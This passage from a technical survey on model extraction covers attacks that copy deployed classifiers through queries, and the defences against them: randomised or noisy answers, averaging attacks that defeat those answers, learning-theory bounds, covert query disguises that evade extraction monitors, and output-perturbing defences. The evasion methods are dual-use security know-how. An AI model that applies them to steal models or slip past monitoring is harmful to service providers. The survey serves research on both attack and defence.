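This defence harms honest customers much more than the attacker, because they get the wrong label 40% of the time, while the attacker pays $3.65 once for a copy that is more reliable than the service. With many classes, voting can work even when most answers are wrong. If a ten-class service returns the true label 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong label appears less than 7% of the time.

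### Services that repeat their errors

The voting proof fails if a repeated query always gets the same answer. A service can ensure this by storing its answers, or by using a secret key to compute from each input whether to give a wrong answer.

An attacker can often ask the same question with a different input. For a halfspace through the origin, x, 2x and 3x share a label, so each gives the attacker another independent vote on it. The service can scale every input to length 1 and round it before deciding whether to give a wrong answer. The attacker then has to use inputs that are farther apart, which makes it harder to locate the boundary precisely by voting. But inputs that round to different points still have independent errors, so a learner that combines answers from many widely spaced points can average the errors out.

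### Errors concentrated at the boundary

In 2014 Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a defence whose error rate depends on the query. The provider trains a normal distribution over halfspaces, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, so that halfspaces drawn from it classify real data accurately. For each query x, the provider draws a new halfspace with weight vector w and returns sign⟨w, x⟩.

In the simple case, w varies equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ. For an input of length 1 at distance m from the average boundary, the drawn halfspace then disagrees with the average one with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses σ = 0.1.

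| Distance from boundary | Chance of a false answer | Repeats for a vote that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 46% | about 850 |
| 0.001 | 49.6% | about 85,000 |

The defence has little effect on a customer whose inputs lie far from the boundary, but an active learner queries points near it, where the answers are close to coin flips. Each tenfold reduction in distance from the boundary multiplies the number of repeats needed by 100, so locating the boundary to within ε takes a number of answers proportional to 1/ε², instead of one that grows logarithmically with 1/ε. Choosing different queries cannot restore the logarithmic growth, because under this kind of noise there is a fixed maximum to the statistical information (Fisher information) that one answer gives about the boundary's position. The error therefore cannot shrink faster than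 one over the square root of the number of queries.

In the original tests on 15 data sets, active learners typically ended up with about ten times the geometric error they had against a fixed halfspace, and the defence caused no notable loss of accuracy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues then tested the defence against query synthesis. For each point that dimension coupling constructed, they drew 1,000 halfspaces and counted how many disagreed with the target. The average fraction was close to one half, sometimes slightly above it. Where the fraction exceeds one half, the majority answer is wrong, so voting makes errors more likely. Their query-synthesis attacks failed to recover the target.

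### Averaging over random points

The same paper describes a nonadaptive attack on this defence. The attacker draws m random points xᵢ from the unit sphere, queries the classifier for their labels yᵢ (+1 or −1), averages the vectors yᵢxᵢ, and scales the result to length 1.

For any fixed halfspace w, the direction of this average approaches that of w as m grows, because the components perpendicular to w cancel out by symmetry. If the service draws a new w for every query, the average points along the mean of the drawn directions, which is μ when w varies equally in every direction. The randomness meant to hide the halfspace therefore averages out. It also shortens the average, so the attacker can tell from its length how noisy the service is.

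In 64 dimensions and with no noise, the average after m queries has a component of about 0.1 along the right direction and a random sideways error of about 1/√m. After 10,000 queries the sideways error is 0.01, about a tenth of the component along the right direction, so the geometric error is about 0.1. In the experiments against the defence, the attack needed at most 10,000 queries for an error of about 0.1 and about 10 million for 0.001. At the usual price, these attacks cost $1 and $1,000. Without the defence, the version-space algorithm copied the breast cancer halfspace to an error of 0.001 with 300 queries, which cost three cents.

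The proof requires many more queries than the experiments used. For 64 dimensions, an error of 0.1, δ = 0.01 and σ = 1/8, it requires about 134 million. The experimenters divided the proof's constant by factors such as 100 or 1,000, so their results show that the attack works in practice, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the smaller query counts.

The defence therefore removed the advantage of active learning without preventing extraction. It strongly deters an attacker who needs a very precise boundary but hardly affects one who accepts an error of 0.1. A service that answers real inputs accurately also gives accurate training labels to any attacker who has real inputs. The service can force an attacker to make as many queries as passive learning requires, but deterring extraction further means giving honest customers worse answers or charging them more.

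### Bounds for arbitrary errors

If the false answers follow no convenient pattern, the attacker is in the agnostic case. A service can also create this case deliberately by answering from a different kind of model than the attacker expects. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest this as a little-studied defence.

Let ν be the share of answers that the best candidate in the attacker's class gets wrong. Passive learning takes about d(ν + ε)/ε² labels to come within ε of that error for a class of VC dimension d. Standard active learners take about θ·d·ν²/ε² labels on top of what they would need without noise, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. Every active learner needs at least about d·ν²/ε² labels in the worst case. All three expressions omit constants and logarithms.

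With d = 64, ν = 0.1 and θ = 1, passive learning needs about 70,000 labels for ε = 0.01, and active learning needs about 6,400. For ε = 0.001, they need about 6.5 million and 640,000. Active learning still needs about a tenth as many labels, but both counts rise about a hundredfold, whereas d·log2(1/ε) would rise only from 425 to 638. At ν = 0.4, passive learning needs only about 2.6 times as many labels as active learning.

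The number of queries needed can depend far more on how the errors are arranged than on how many there are. When 40% of answers were false at random, copying the digits halfspace took 36,546 queries. The copy's excess error would be about 0.000006 if inputs were spread evenly over all directions. For the same error rate and precision, the worst-case agnostic bound, which allows any arrangement of errors, is on the order of 250 billion queries. Random errors are easy to average out because the answer is equally likely to be correct for every input.

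Newer theory is more favourable to active learning than these standard bounds. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes the disagreement coefficient from the leading term of the bound for every class of classifiers. That term is smaller than the number of labels passive learning needs by a factor proportional to ν. This is an improvement for deep networks, whose disagreement coefficient can be as large as the pool, but it does not restore logarithmic growth. Without noise the leading term vanishes, but the remaining terms must still be large enough to cover pools such as Dasgupta's circle, where active learning saves no labels.

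*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) covers answers that are wrong with probability at most β on each input. Its analysis uses the star number, which is the size of the largest set of points where some classifier can have its label changed at any one point, and no other, to match another classifier in the class. For the 1,000 points on the circle, the star number is 1,000. Leaving out logarithms, active learning is guaranteed to beat passive learning when the star number is far below d/ε without noise, or far below (1 − 2β)d/ε with it. For d = 64, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.4, noise lowers this threshold from 6,400 to 1,280.

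*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) compares its algorithm with the best possible learner for the same problem instead of with passive learning. The algorithm uses at most about log|H| times as many queries as that learner, where |H| is the number of candidate classifiers.

An attacker who accepts a less accurate copy can keep most of the saving. The query-synthesis algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues keeps its low query count on Gaussian inputs even when the errors in the answers are arbitrary, but the copy's error can be a constant multiple of ν, plus ε, instead of ν plus ε. If 1% of answers are false, the copy might be wrong on several per cent of inputs. Getting within ε of the best possible error is computationally hard even with queries, at least when the copy must be a halfspace.

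Even randomness near the boundary does not always remove the saving. In logistic regression, the label is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−⟨w, x⟩)). *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that, with such labels, active learners who may repeat queries can sometimes need exponentially fewer labels than passive ones. One reason is that some queries can be much less noisy than others. Multiplying x by 1,000 also multiplies ⟨w, x⟩ by 1,000, so an attacker who may send such inputs gets nearly certain answers even at small angles to the boundary. This does not work against the defence of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, because scaling x there scales the noise equally.

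### Queries that look like ordinary use

A service might prefer to detect attackers and leave other customers' answers unchanged. The halfspace attacks are easy to detect. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a standard statistical test to compare constructed queries with the target's training data. For the Adult data set, fewer than 100 queries from the version-space algorithm were enough to reject the hypothesis that the queries and the training data had the same distribution, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. They warn that honest customers may also submit unusual inputs.

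But an attacker may be able to disguise the queries. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) studied a learner whose queries and answers are all visible to an observer with limited computing power. They required that the observer learn nothing beyond what some random labelled examples would reveal. In particular, the observer must be unable to distinguish the queries from random inputs.

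Their method rests on a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). Its task is to find a hidden set of features from random inputs, each labelled by whether an odd number of those features are 1, with some labels flipped. Cryptographers know no efficient algorithm for it. For a target that is itself a parity, the attacker disguises a query as follows:

1. Obtain the labels of some random inputs.
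2. Secretly choose some of those inputs and add them to the real query, feature by feature, with 1 + 1 = 0.
3. Flip a few random features and send the result.
4. Add the labels of the chosen inputs to the answer, again with 1 + 1 = 0, to recover the label of the real query.

Suppose the target is x₁ + x₃ and the attacker wants the label of 1000. The chosen random inputs are 0110 and 1011, with labels 1 and 0. Adding them to 1000 gives 0101, and flipping the last feature gives 0100. The service returns 0, and adding the labels 1 and 0 to this answer gives 1, which is the correct label of 1000. The flip doesn't affect the result because the target ignores the last feature. If a flip hits a relevant feature, the decoded answer is wrong, so the attacker must keep flips rare.

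For decision trees, the attacker cannot decode each answer separately, but it can combine the answers to find the large Fourier coefficients for small sets of features, which are enough to build an accurate copy. The ordinary Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm offers no such secrecy, since anyone who sees its queries and answers can also learn the tree.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) derives a limit on detection from this. It calls a monitor complete if honest customers can use the service freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. For targets that small decision trees can compute, no efficient monitor that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound, unless LPN is easier than cryptographers believe.

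The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but particular monitors may still work well. Disguised queries look like random strings of yes-or-no answers, while real loan applications have correlated features, so a monitor that models those correlations could detect the attack. The 2023 paper extends the disguise to other distributions with independent features, but only for targets that depend on very few features.

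The result also matters only where learning from random examples is computationally hard, a restriction that Canetti and Karchmer state and *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) describes as necessary. Noise-free halfspaces are easy to learn from random examples, so an attacker there can send random inputs and use as many queries as passive learning needs. For trees, disguised queries preserve the main benefit of query synthesis, which is less computation.

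### Altered outputs from deep networks

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, reports that most published defences either monitor queries or alter outputs. It also reports that attackers can fool many of them, and that others work only under specific conditions. Zhao and colleagues add that protecting a model without degrading its answers is especially hard in high-stakes uses, which need both security and accuracy.

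Some defences for networks alter the class probabilities but leave the most likely class unchanged. They don't affect honest customers or attackers who use only the label, but they harm customers who rely on the probabilities, for instance to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Such a defence can at most limit the attacker to label-only access, which was enough for ActiveThief to reach 98% fidelity on MNIST.

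*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more aggressive defence. It measures how close each query lies to the centre of its predicted class in the target's internal representation, because a preliminary experiment found that central examples train better copies than outlying ones. A query at the centre scores 0.92, one at the average distance 0.5, and one at twice that distance 0.08. The service also tracks how much of each class's sensitive region the queries have covered.

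Below a set threshold, a service using QUEEN changes the probabilities only slightly. Above it, the service uses its own networks to estimate what the attacker's copy would predict, then returns probabilities designed to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. QUEEN outperformed earlier defences in tests against various attacks, including adaptive ones that try to reconstruct the original probabilities. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as relatively small.

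In uncertainty-based active learning, the attacker queries inputs on which the copy is undecided. Many of these probably lie far from any class centre, and QUEEN treats such inputs as the least sensitive. But if QUEEN's preliminary experiment is right, they are also less useful for training the copy, which is consistent with the weak results of choosing queries by entropy alone in several extraction experiments.

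A service can also return true answers but make customers do more computation to get each one. Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, argue that detecting queries or altering outputs always trades off against usefulness. Their service makes customers solve a computational puzzle before they can read a prediction, and the puzzle gets harder as a customer's queries reveal more information. In their tests, this multiplied the computing effort by up to 100 for attackers and up to 2 for regular users. The service measures information with an ensemble of models, and the measure is highest where the models disagree. An attacker who selects uncertain inputs would therefore send fewer queries but have to solve harder puzzles, which could cancel part of the saving.
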